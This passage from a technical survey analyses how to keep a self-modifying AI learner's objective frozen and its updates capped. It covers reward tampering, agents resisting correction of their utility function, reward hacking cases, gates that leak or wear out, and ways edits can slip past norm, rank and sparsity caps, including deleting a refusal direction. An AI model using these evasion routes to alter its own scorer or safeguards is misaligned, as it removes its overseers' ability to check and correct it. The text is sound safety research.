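A designer may be able to say what standard a self-modifying learner will be judged by, even when nobody can predict what the learner will become. Freezing the objective keeps that standard fixed, in the hope that later changes will continue in the same direction. Selfwrite's hidden gate is based on this idea.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The simplest protection is to run the objective module as a separate process. The learner submits its answers and gets back a number or a decision, and the operating system blocks the learner from accessing the module's memory. When a Selfwrite session ends, the loop reruns the session's final program from scratch in a new sandbox and checks the resulting edit before grading it, as Zhang and Li describe. The operator can keep grading scripts in read-only storage, and can do the same with the weights if the scorer is a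 reward model (a neural network trained to imitate human ratings).

A reward model also needs protection from the training code. Suppose the score is $a \cdot y$, where $y$ describes the learner's behaviour and starts at 2, and $a$ is a weight inside the scorer and starts at 1. The initial score is 2. If the training code treats both numbers as adjustable, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves $y$ to 2.1 and $a$ to 1.2, and the score rises to 2.52. Changing $y$ alone would have raised it only to 2.1, so most of the gain comes from changing the scorer. This happens because gradient ascent adjusts every parameter on its list, and it requires no scheming by the learner. Leaving $a$ off the list prevents gradient steps from updating the scorer. In some training methods, the gradient still passes through the scorer on its way to the learner. This leaves the scorer unchanged but gives the optimiser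 exact directions for raising the score, including directions that exploit the scorer's flaws.

A locked scorer is of little use if the learner can look up the answers. Selfwrite's gate problems come from a pool of 14,738. Zhang and Li removed duplicates before splitting the pool, so that no gate problem would also appear in the material the model may study, which includes the statements and answers of more than 13,000 other problems.

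These are ordinary engineering measures, and they work as long as the learner cannot break out. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) argues that isolation and encryption are unlikely to keep working as agents become more capable, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. It focuses instead on designs that give the agent no reason to interfere.

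### Four things that "frozen" can mean

Their running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Two stored numbers set the reward:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designer wants diamonds, so the intended values are $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. By mistake, the stored values initially reward rocks. They change to the intended values if the agent walks over a square that represents the user. Each value also has its own square, and stepping on it flips that value's sign. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to $+1$ and collect everything.

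Write protection would disable the squares that flip the numbers. The agent's objective would then be fixed but wrong, and it would push rocks. If the protection also prevented the user from changing the numbers, the mistake would be permanent.

In a second version, the agent has a camera with a narrow view, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest image of the goal area. On one square, the agent can stick a picture of a diamond over part of the lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover the whole lens with these pictures and then go to the goal area. The reward formula and its numbers stay the same throughout.

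Suppose that in every training map the diamond is the object closest to the agent. A network that has learned to push diamonds earns the same rewards as one that has learned to push the closest object, so training could produce either. They behave differently only on a map where a rock is closer.

A claim that an objective is frozen can therefore refer to the module's parameters, the inputs it receives, how well its score tracks what the designer wanted, or the goal the learner has acquired. Write protection fixes only the parameters. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mostly analyse the parameters and the inputs. They set aside the choice of a good reward function and the case where a trained model has a goal of its own.

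### Would an agent want to change its objective?

An agent that is able to rewrite its objective may still have no reason to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent with complete freedom in this respect. Each of its actions has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the utility function that will guide its next action. Whether it uses this freedom depends on how it values the future, and they compare three ways of doing so:

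$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}\Big],\quad Q^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Big],\quad Q^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Big]$$

The factor $\gamma < 1$ discounts later utility. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, $u_{k+1}$, while the other two agents judge every moment by their present one, $u_t$. The expectation marked "same" is calculated as if the agent will keep choosing actions in the same way, while the one marked "changed" accounts for the different actions that a new utility function leads to.

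Everitt, Filan and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$, that normal play earns 0.6 per move on average, and that after the replacement the agent would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per move by the old measure. Leaving the function alone is worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. The hedonistic agent values the replacement at $1/(1-0.9)=10$ and makes it. The ignorant agent values both options at 6 because it overlooks the effect on its own later play, so it may make the change by accident. The realistic agent values the replacement at $0.6+0.9\times 1=1.5$, counting the current move and the careless play that follows, so it leaves its utility function alone.

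Their main theorem generalises the last case. If a realistic agent chooses its first policy optimally, every policy it later switches to will also be optimal by the *original* utility function. The proof works like checking a loop invariant. The first policy is optimal by assumption. An agent following an optimal policy will not install a successor that would act worse in some situation that could arise, because that would lower the value of the action that installs it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem also allows changes that leave the value equal, and shows that these are harmless by the agent's own standard.

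The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent has to foresee what its modifications will do, and neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world may depend on those modifications. An agent that meets these conditions will preserve whatever utility function it starts with. If the designer got that function wrong and tries to correct it, the agent will resist. If the designer meant the function to improve through learning, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns.

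Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show how a designer might avoid this resistance. In the grid world, an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later actions avoids the user, keeps the mistaken reward function and gathers rocks. An agent can instead be designed to plan as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions, even though this may be false. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or cause a change to its reward function. It happens to walk past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. This second design suits an objective that people expect to correct, while the first suits one that needs protection from accidents. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might change the function to convince them that it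 would cooperate.

These theorems are hard to apply to a language model that edits itself, because they describe an agent by the formula it uses to value the future, and nobody has shown that a trained network such as the one in Selfwrite follows one of these formulas. For now, a designer can use the theorems to decide which planning methods to avoid, but not to justify leaving the scorer unprotected.

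### Tampering with the inputs

A realistic chess agent that won't modify its utility function might still alter the chessboard program to report a win. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to turn any observation into any other. For an agent whose observations include its reward, the best program always outputs the maximum reward of 1.

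A short calculation shows when such an agent would use the box. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, where the last term generously assumes full reward if there is no box. Using it is therefore the better choice once

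$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, the agent will use the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists. At 0.9 per step, the threshold rises to 91%. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but an agent that is certain enough will always switch unless honest work already earns the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One has a goal defined by what it observes, and can program the box to show the goal as achieved. The other tries to predict its observations, and can use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use, since it would learn nothing new about the world from the box. They also note that a Gödel machine's proof requirement would not stop it from using the box. If the environment can alter the agent's code, the reward-seeking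 agent also aims to keep its code intact, because otherwise it can't collect the false reward. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. These informal arguments concern idealised agents with unlimited computing power, so they establish a motive but give little indication of how soon a real system might act on it.

One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's own estimate of the state of the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that has covered its camera lens still has the information that the diamonds are fake. This works only if the scorer interprets the agent's internal state correctly. In an example from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as $(0.9,\,0.1)$, and a later model represents the same belief as $(0.1,\,0.9)$. A fixed reward function would then reward the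 opposite behaviour. This is a serious obstacle for a self-modifying learner, because its internal representations may change with every edit to its weights.

Selfwrite leaves little room for input tampering because its loop sets the problems and checks the answers itself. An agent that works in the open world has more room to tamper, because its scorer often relies on logs, files and reports that the agent helped produce. Those inputs are inside the agent's write perimeter even if the scorer is outside it.

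### When the score stops tracking the aim

A scorer with protected parameters and accurate inputs can still reward the wrong thing. Every practical score is a proxy for what people want, and training favours behaviour that raises the proxy, whether or not it serves the purpose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard demonstration, which Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They optimised a model against one reward model and graded it with another that was not used in the optimisation. The gap between the two scores measures over-optimisation.

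*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on written marking criteria. Its baseline run trained a model on medical questions and also tracked its score on a harder medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but around step 240 the benchmark score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training score kept climbing to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 points.

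The flaw a model exploits can be simple. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the model in training then apologised persistently until the run collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. During training, 141 of its answers to 320 held-out questions went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The decline seems to have begun early, since accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 while the training reward rose. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), practitioners describe a run in which the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% as the reward rose to about 0.50. They traced the problem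 to how the reward was constructed.

An imperfect score doesn't have to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rates every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks every pair of answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Optimisation does harm when the errors favour particular kinds of answer, because it then produces more of those answers.

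A frozen scorer becomes less accurate as the learner changes. The obvious response is to update the scorer as well, but then it no longer serves as a fixed point for prediction. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round achieves less than the one before.

### How a fixed gate wears out

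An acceptance gate has the same weakness even if its answers are indisputable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that optimising against a reward model closely resembles choosing among random draws using noisy comparisons. A gate that merges whichever of several edits scores best makes this kind of choice directly, so it selects partly for luck.

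Suppose that eight candidate edits are all useless, and that their measured gains are independent and equally likely to fall above or below zero. The chance that at least one gain looks positive is

$$1-2^{-8}\approx 99.6\%$$

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, the best of the eight will show a false gain of about 1.42 standard errors on average. This average rises with the number of candidates, to 2.16 for forty and 3.24 for a thousand.

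The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the standard error for Selfwrite. The original model got 76.30% of test attempts right and solved 82.60% of problems at least once in four attempts. These results fit a model that almost always succeeds or almost always fails on about four problems in five, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% on the rest. Chance variation between attempts would then give a measured gain a standard error of about 0.6 points. The best of eight useless edits would appear to gain about 0.8 points, and the four edits that Selfwrite merged had measured gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points.

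However, the gains are not quite independent, because the loop subtracts the same current score from all eight. If the edits are useless, the scores of the current model and the eight candidates all come from the same distribution, so each of the nine is equally likely to be the highest. The chance of a false gain is then 8 in 9, or 89%, and its average size is about 0.6 points.

Selfwrite's reported gains add up exactly to its gate accuracies, so the winning score in one generation, including any luck, is the score to beat in the next. The chance that at least one useless edit passes therefore falls to 47% in the second generation and 20% in the fifth. Luck alone would produce four merges in a row only about 3% of the time, so some of the merged edits were probably real improvements. The gain on the test set also suggests this. Still, the gate gain of 2.50 points exceeds the test gain of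 1.45 by 1.05 points, which is close to the 0.9 or so that picking the best of forty candidates is estimated to add.

The same luck makes the gate more likely to reject real improvements. If the current model's score is 0.9 points too high, a new edit that truly adds half a point will usually fail. No edit passed in Selfwrite's fifth generation. The model may have stopped producing useful edits, or the gate may have become too hard to pass, and the gate's scores are not enough to tell which.

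Even a gate that nobody can read leaks information. Selfwrite's later sessions receive the numbers of the gate problems that each earlier edit fixed, and their tools can load and combine earlier edits. A session could therefore merge two edits that fixed different problems, which would fit the gate without revealing any questions. Zhang and Li don't say whether any session tried this.

A larger margin would reduce false gains. With independent errors, requiring a gain of 2.5 standard errors lowers the chance that any of eight useless edits passes to about 5%. In Selfwrite this would mean a gain of 1.5 points, which none of the merged edits achieved. Using more problems would shrink the required gain, but the gate would need about nine times as many, or 4,500, to accept half-point gains on the same terms.

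Fresh problems prevent luck from carrying over if the loop scores both the current model and the new candidate on them. But the supply is limited, and at 500 new gate problems per generation, Selfwrite's pool would last about 27 generations, and only if the model were no longer allowed to study those problems.

A designer can also set a budget that fixes in advance how many results the gate will return before it is retired and how much each result reveals. If the gate returns only "accept" or "reject", ten results can lead a search to at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ candidates. A margin of about 3.9 standard errors would keep the chance of accepting any useless one below 5%. If the gate instead returns lists of fixed and broken problems, each list reveals far more than one bit, and no comparable margin would be practical. The shrinking error allowance in Wu and colleagues' statistical gate is another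 such budget.

### Self-WSP: selection without understanding

A second experiment with a fixed loop shows how much selection can contribute. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights, can become better at mathematics by editing its own weights. It follows a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, improved the same small model by editing its weights.

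The model receives a list of 318 weight arrays. It picks one or two, is given summary statistics and up to 64 of their values, and proposes a simple change, such as multiplying a block of numbers by a constant. A fixed loop applies the change to a copy of the model and tests the copy on two batches of practice questions. If the copy does no worse on either batch and answers enough more questions correctly overall, it replaces the current model and proposes the next edit. Each round uses new practice batches. Ling and colleagues chose the best models at the end using separate validation questions, which the model is never given while editing.

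The best of many runs raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 11.8% to 62.2%, and on MATH500, a set of harder problems, from 7.0% to 32.2%. One successful edit changed only 16 numbers. Twelve ordinary runs, chosen before the search began and tested regardless of how they turned out, had smaller average gains of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500.

The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole array, which the instructions forbade. The first layer received 62% of the valid edits when the arrays were listed in layer order, but only 2.9% when the order was random. The model's written explanations were also a poor basis for predicting what it would do. It said that the edit behind a model that reached 61.0% on GSM8K would undo a multiplication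 by $-1.9795$, but the edit multiplied by nearly the same number again. Another explanation was just a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from a practice answer.

Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits, and kept the loop the same. On GSM8K, the best random search reached 32.8%, compared with 31.9% for self-editing under the same interface. On MATH500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of tries and reached 13.6% with about 70% more. The model's proposals therefore seem somewhat better than chance on the harder problems. This comparison used the version of the experiment with a randomly ordered list. The version in layer order scored much higher, but it was not compared with random search. Ling and colleagues also tested a frozen editor, where the original model wrote every edit and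 only the problem-solver changed. It did about as well on average, so letting the edits change the editor brought no clear benefit.

When an edit had to gain only one answer on a batch of 32 questions, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on the validation questions. Requiring a gain of three answers on batches of 128 helped, but on the harder problems a third of such rounds still lowered accuracy. Using new questions in each round did not fully offset the effects of a small margin and repeated tries within the round.

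The original model often got stuck repeating itself, and on about 90% of questions it ran out of space before it finished. Nearly every answer that an edit corrected was one that the original model had never completed. The loop rewarded correct answers, and it succeeded by breaking the repetition, which was the easiest way to get more of them. An observer who knew how the loop scored edits and knew about this weakness could have guessed what kind of change would succeed, without knowing which numbers would change or what else would change with them.

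### What a frozen objective predicts

If a gate scores the same problems in the same way each time and merges only improvements, the score of the current model never falls. This invariant holds for Selfwrite's loop whatever the model writes. Its implications for other behaviour depend on how that behaviour varies among the candidates.

Take some trait that the gate does not measure, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across candidate edits, between the change in this trait and the measured gain, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the change in the trait. If both follow a joint normal distribution and the average edit leaves the trait alone, choosing the best of eight candidates shifts it by an average of

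$$1.42\,\rho\,\sigma$$

With a correlation of $-0.3$, each generation would lower the refusal rate by about $0.43\,\sigma$, even though nobody selected for that. With a correlation of zero, the rate would drift at random, and the gate would not correct it. Freezing the objective therefore makes it possible to forecast which changes will be selected for, as long as someone also measures what tends to change with them.

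The frozen score doesn't show what the learner will pursue. Two models with the same score on every gate problem can have different aims, like the two grid-world networks that pushed diamonds and nearby objects. If a learner acquired an aim of its own and planned as the realistic agent does, the 2016 theorem suggests that it would try to preserve that aim, which need not match the frozen score. A learner could also satisfy the gate while changing in other ways. Selfwrite's rank cap allows edits of much higher rank than the rank-one edit its instructions suggest. The extra rank could hold a change that has no effect on mathematics, and the gate would accept it along with the rank-one edit.

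The reports on Selfwrite and Self-WSP describe nothing of this kind, and the small model in Self-WSP could hardly have planned it. But the forecast from selection depends on the correlation $\rho$, which can still change when the gate is frozen because each edited model writes the next set of candidates.

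## Limiting the size of each update

An edit that passes a frozen gate may also change a great deal that the gate doesn't score. Selfwrite therefore checks the size of every edit before grading it. An update cap like this treats all change as a risk, whatever its purpose. It keeps the learner close to a tested version of itself, in the hope that the learner will go on behaving much like that version.

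### Where the cap acts

The most familiar cap is gradient clipping, which the training program applies. The program measures the length of the gradient $g$ and shortens it if it exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right)$$

If the gradient is clipped to length $c$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is fixed, a plain gradient step can't be longer than $\eta c$. A self-modifying learner can break this limit if it sets its own learning rate, because the rate multiplies the gradient after clipping. For example, a gradient clipped to length 1 still produces a step of length 50 if the learner sets the rate to 50. Ordinary optimisers such as Adam can also weaken the limit. Adam divides the gradient by a running average of its recent size, so shrinking every gradient tenfold leaves the steps about as long as before. To limit how far the weights move, the program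 has to clip the final weight change just before it stores the new weights.

Irie's self-referential matrix passes its learning rate through a sigmoid, which keeps the rate below one. The matrix can't rewrite the sigmoid, so this cap is a hard constraint that needs no separate program to enforce it.

Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, describe a network that has a similar mixture of freedom and fixed limits. Some of its weights are fixed, and others, the plastic weights $P$, change while it works. After each trial, a small control network receives the main network's last layer of activity and a signal for whether the answer was right. It outputs a single number $m$, which sets how strongly the trial changes the plastic weights:

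$$P(t+1)=\lambda P(t)+\eta\, m\, h_i h_{i-1}^{\top}$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ and $h_i$ are the activities of the layers on either side of the weights. Outer training sets the rate $\eta$ and the decay factor $\lambda\le 1$, and both stay fixed while the network learns.

An update is non-expansive if applying it to two different sets of weights never moves them further apart. The decay term is non-expansive because it multiplies the gap between two sets of plastic weights by $\lambda$. The full update may not be, because different plastic weights lead to different activity and a different $m$, so the added term can widen the gap.

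A weaker guarantee does follow from the design. The layer activities lie between $-1$ and 1, and the control network is a fixed function of bounded inputs, so $m$ can't exceed some maximum size $M$. The plastic weights start at zero, so if $\lambda<1$, every one of them satisfies

$$|P|\le \eta M(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots)=\frac{\eta M}{1-\lambda}$$

If $\eta M=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, no plastic weight exceeds 2. If $\lambda=1$, the weights do not decay and the limit rises by 0.1 per trial, reaching 100 after a thousand trials.

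A network with bounded plasticity can still learn useful things. In one test, AutoHebb saw neighbouring pairs from a hidden ranking of eight items, such as A above B and B above C. It then had to rank pairs it had not seen, such as A and C, with its plastic weights frozen. Levine and colleagues report that it did better than competing learning models on tasks of this kind, although the tasks are small.

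Selfwrite's loop applies its cap from outside by inspecting each finished edit. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that edit neural networks, also enforces hard edit budgets, partly to prevent brute-force trial and error. It reports that the editing models still can't repair large language models precisely enough to avoid severe damage elsewhere.

A learned optimiser, which is a network that outputs weight updates in place of a formula such as gradient descent, needs a different safeguard because it may work well on problems like those it was trained on and fail badly on others. A guard in the training program can compute both the learned step and a plain gradient step, and use the gradient step whenever the learned one fails a check. Suppose the loss is $w^2/2$ and the weight is at 4, so the loss is 8. A gradient step with a rate of 0.5 moves the weight to 2, where the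 loss is 2. If the learned step would move the weight to 0.5, the loss would be 0.125, so the guard accepts it. If the learned step would move the weight to $-6$, the loss would be 18, so the guard uses the gradient step and moves the weight to 2.

The check can require the learned step to lower the loss at least as much as a gradient step from the same point, and use the gradient step otherwise. This limits how much an update can harm the measured loss, but not how large the update can be. The check also needs a loss and a gradient. Irie's matrix uses neither during operation, so the simplest fallback there would be to leave the weights unchanged.

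### The limit built into the self-referential matrix

The sigmoid and the softmax together cap every change that Irie's matrix can make to itself. Let $a=\phi(k_t)$ be the softmaxed key and $b=\phi(q_t)$ the softmaxed query. The update is then

$$W_t-W_{t-1}=\sigma(\beta_t)\,W_{t-1}(b-a)\,a^{\top}$$

The spectral norm of an outer product is the product of the lengths of its two vectors, and a matrix stretches no vector by more than its own spectral norm. Therefore

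$$\|W_t-W_{t-1}\|_2\le\sigma(\beta_t)\,\|W_{t-1}\|_2\,\|b-a\|\,\|a\|$$

The entries of $a$ are positive and sum to one, as do those of $b$, so neither vector is longer than 1. Their squared distance is $\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2a\cdot b$, which is at most 2. Since $\sigma(\beta_t)$ is less than one, a single step changes the matrix by less than $\sqrt2$ times its spectral norm. The same bound holds for the full version, because each of its four learning rates is below one.

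This limit holds for every input, but it is very loose, since a change of 141% is large enough to replace the matrix altogether. The limit also grows with the matrix. By the triangle inequality, the spectral norm could grow by a factor of up to $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$ at each step, or about 6,700 over ten steps.

The matrix may not be able to grow that fast, but it can grow exponentially. One example is a matrix with two inputs, where the two entries in each key, query and learning-rate row are equal. Because the softmaxed input sums to one, the key, query and rate are the same for every input. These rows also never change, because the update adds a multiple of $a^\top$ to each row, and that multiple is proportional to the row times $(b-a)$, which is zero when the row's entries are equal.

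The key rows can be chosen so that $a=(0.75,\,0.25)$, and the other rows so that $b$ is close to $(1,\,0)$ and the learning rate is close to 1. Then, if the two entries of the answer row differ, each step widens the gap between them by nearly 12.5%. At 12% a step, the gap is more than 80,000 times as large after a hundred steps. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this matrix, but the cap doesn't rule it out. VisionHOPE's limit prevents such growth in its own memories because the limit applies to the whole factor by which each memory changes.

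### How capped steps add up

Selfwrite's cap has the same weakness over a run of edits. Each edit may change a matrix by 10% of its *current* norm, so a larger matrix gets a larger allowance. If every edit enlarges the matrix as much as possible in the same direction, its distance from the starting point after $n$ edits is

$$\|W_n-W_0\|=(1.1^n-1)\,\|W_0\|$$

That is 46% of the starting norm after the four edits Selfwrite merged, 61% after the five its generations allowed, and 114% after eight. These are upper limits, since real edits may partly cancel or point in different directions.

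A matrix can also lose all resemblance to its starting point without growing. If the matrix is treated as one long vector, an edit that changes it by 10% can rotate it by about 0.1 radians. After 16 such edits, it could be at a right angle (about 1.57 radians) to the original, with the same norm as before. The ranks of successive edits can also add up. Five edits of rank 64 can produce a total change of rank 320, and 79 are enough for a full-rank change to a matrix with 5,000 rows.

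Measuring each edit against the *starting* norm would remove the compounding, but the limit on total change would still rise to 50% after five edits and 80% after eight. To stop it rising, the check has to cap the total, for example by keeping a copy of the starting weights and rejecting any edit that would take the matrix more than, say, 10% away from them. This works for any number of edits, as long as the learner can't write to the stored copy. A learner that could replace the copy with its current weights could move another 10% after each replacement.

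A designer can also limit the path length, which counts every change even if a later one cancels it. A weight that moves from 0 to 0.1 and back five times has a path length of 1 and ends where it began. A limit on distance would let this learner continue forever, while a limit on path length eventually stops it from learning. Stopping is safer but unsuitable for a system that has to keep adapting.

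Another option is to shrink the cap over time, as Wu and colleagues' gate does with its tolerance for error. If the cap starts at 5% and halves with each edit, the total change stays below $e^{0.1}-1$, or about 10.5%, however many edits follow. By the tenth edit, the cap is only about 0.01%.

### What a small edit can remove

A total budget is useful only if a small change in the weights causes a small change in behaviour. Selfwrite's instructions suggest an edit that shows why this condition can fail. To weaken the output of a matrix $W$ along a unit vector $d$, the edit replaces $W$ with $W'=W-\alpha\,d\,d^{\top}W$.

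The Frobenius norm of this change is $\alpha\|d^\top W\|$. If the matrix has $D$ output rows, there are $D$ perpendicular directions in its output space, and the squared norms $\|d^\top W\|^2$ for these directions add up to $\|W\|^2$. If the matrix writes equally strongly along all of them, each accounts for a share $1/D$, and the relative size of the edit is

$$\frac{\|W'-W\|}{\|W\|}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt D}$$

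When $D=5{,}000$, completely deleting one direction requires an edit with 1.4% of the matrix's norm. Deleting $m$ perpendicular directions requires a fraction $\sqrt{m/D}$ of the norm, so a cap of 10% allows about 50 of them. That edit has rank 50, so it is also within Selfwrite's rank limit of 64. Five such edits could delete about 245 directions, nearly 5% of the matrix's output space.

One direction can matter a great deal. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) cites *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), whose title states its finding. Deleting a direction from one matrix removes only that matrix's contribution to it, but Selfwrite's cap applies to each matrix separately, so a single edit could delete the same direction from many matrices.

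Fan and colleagues also report figures that help to check the formula. A language model removed 5% of one direction from two matrices in its eighth layer, and the change came to 0.6% of the first matrix's norm and 0.1% of the second's. For 5,000 rows, the formula predicts 0.07%, which is about right for the second matrix but far too low for the first, which evidently writes much more strongly along that direction. Deleting the direction completely from the first matrix would change it by about 12% of its norm and exceed Selfwrite's limit. A norm cap therefore gives some protection to directions along which a matrix writes strongly, though a learner could still delete such a direction in two smaller edits.

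### Four models edit themselves

Fan and colleagues let four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, edit themselves without training. Each model began with a summary of how it failed on mathematics problems. It could then write code to inspect and change its weights, read its activations, and test an edit by answering the same problems with and without it. Each session allowed up to 200 code runs and 20 model runs. The system blocked gradients and optimisers, and rejected edits that changed the input or output layers or only rescaled a whole array.

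The 2B model made no edit. The 4B model's edits lowered its score to zero in its own tests, and it withdrew them at the end. The 9B model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on 200 unseen problems from 47.5% to 0%. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could have shown a loss of accuracy.

The 27B model did better. In one set of eight sessions, the system tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. On 490 unseen problems with eight answers each, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 61.3% with the second session's edit and to 63.8% with the eighth's, which was the best. That edit added 0.5 to one kind of bias in every linear-attention layer. A limit on rank would hardly restrict it, because a bias vector has rank at most one.

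Much of the gain seems to come from finishing more answers within the limit of 16,384 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In an earlier session with a shorter limit, 80.5% of the unedited model's answers ran out of space, but 96% of those it completed were correct. The gain may therefore depend on the token limit.

Each session also started from the original weights, so the results don't show edits building on one another. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the sessions, but three edits in random order would each improve on the last one-sixth of the time. Their claim that the ability emerges with scale is also tentative. Each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and when the 27B model worked under the same token limit as the others, it withdrew its edit too.

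The smaller models' failures suggest where a norm cap would help most. The 4B and 9B models added random noise, multiplied by 0.01, to parts of their weights. Fan and colleagues give enough detail about one matrix in the 27B model to estimate that a typical entry is about 0.011 in size. If the smaller models' matrices are similar, the noise had about 90% of the norm of the matrix it was added to, and Selfwrite's check would have rejected it. The cap would stop clumsy edits like these but allow skilled ones like the 27B model's edit to its eighth layer, which changed less than 1% of either matrix's norm.

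### Editing 0.016% of a model

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described an even smaller edit in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In this demonstration, which Ling and colleagues followed in Self-WSP, GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra could inspect the small model's weights with Python and examine its answers to practice problems. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, Astra traced the small model's repetitive output to one direction in layers 15 and 19.

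Astra changed 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21% to 62.3%. The same method did not significantly improve the mathematics performance of Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely repeated itself.

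*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the edit stopped the repetition without improving the model's mathematical ability. It also cites an analysis by Pyke that found a much smaller gain with different settings for generating answers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a test score may come from search rather than understanding.

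However Astra found the edit, reversing it would be an equally small change and would take the same model from 48.1% back to 7.9% under the same settings. A limit of 0.02% on the share of weights that may change would therefore allow a very damaging edit as well as a very helpful one.

A limit on the number of changed weights is particularly weak when the learner can change each weight by any amount. Fan and colleagues showed this by deliberately damaging a copy of the 27B model. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise 200 times the typical size of its entries, and accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero. If the matrix has about 5,000 rows, this changes 0.16% of its entries but adds noise with a norm about eight times that of the original matrix. A cap on the norm of the update would block this change, but a generous cap on the number of changed weights would not.

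The 27B model then repaired the damaged copy by trimming unusually large weights in 20 matrices. The repair changed only 0.013% of the weights in those matrices and brought accuracy back to 33%. When Fan and colleagues trimmed only the matrix they had damaged, accuracy reached 55%. The unnecessary trimming in the other 19 matrices had lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

A model that understands how networks compute can also put a lot of behaviour into a few weights. Goworek and colleagues examined a network that Astra had written, weight by weight, to play the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and some were as large as 1,000. In a network trained to play games in the ordinary way, nearly all the weights were nonzero and none was above 9. A learner with this skill could respond to a cap on the number of changes by making fewer, larger ones. A cap on the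 norm of the update would make that harder, but the learner could still choose the directions that affect behaviour most.

### Limiting the effect on behaviour

One alternative is to limit how much an update changes chosen behaviour, and allow larger steps in directions that barely affect it. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (Javidnia, 2026) describes a training procedure of this kind. The procedure first computes the unrestricted update, which it uses only for comparison. It then estimates which directions in weight space most affect the network's outputs on stored examples, and removes those directions from the update. The learner moves in the remaining directions as far as a limit on the estimated change in behaviour allows. If a required check fails, the procedure rejects the whole update.

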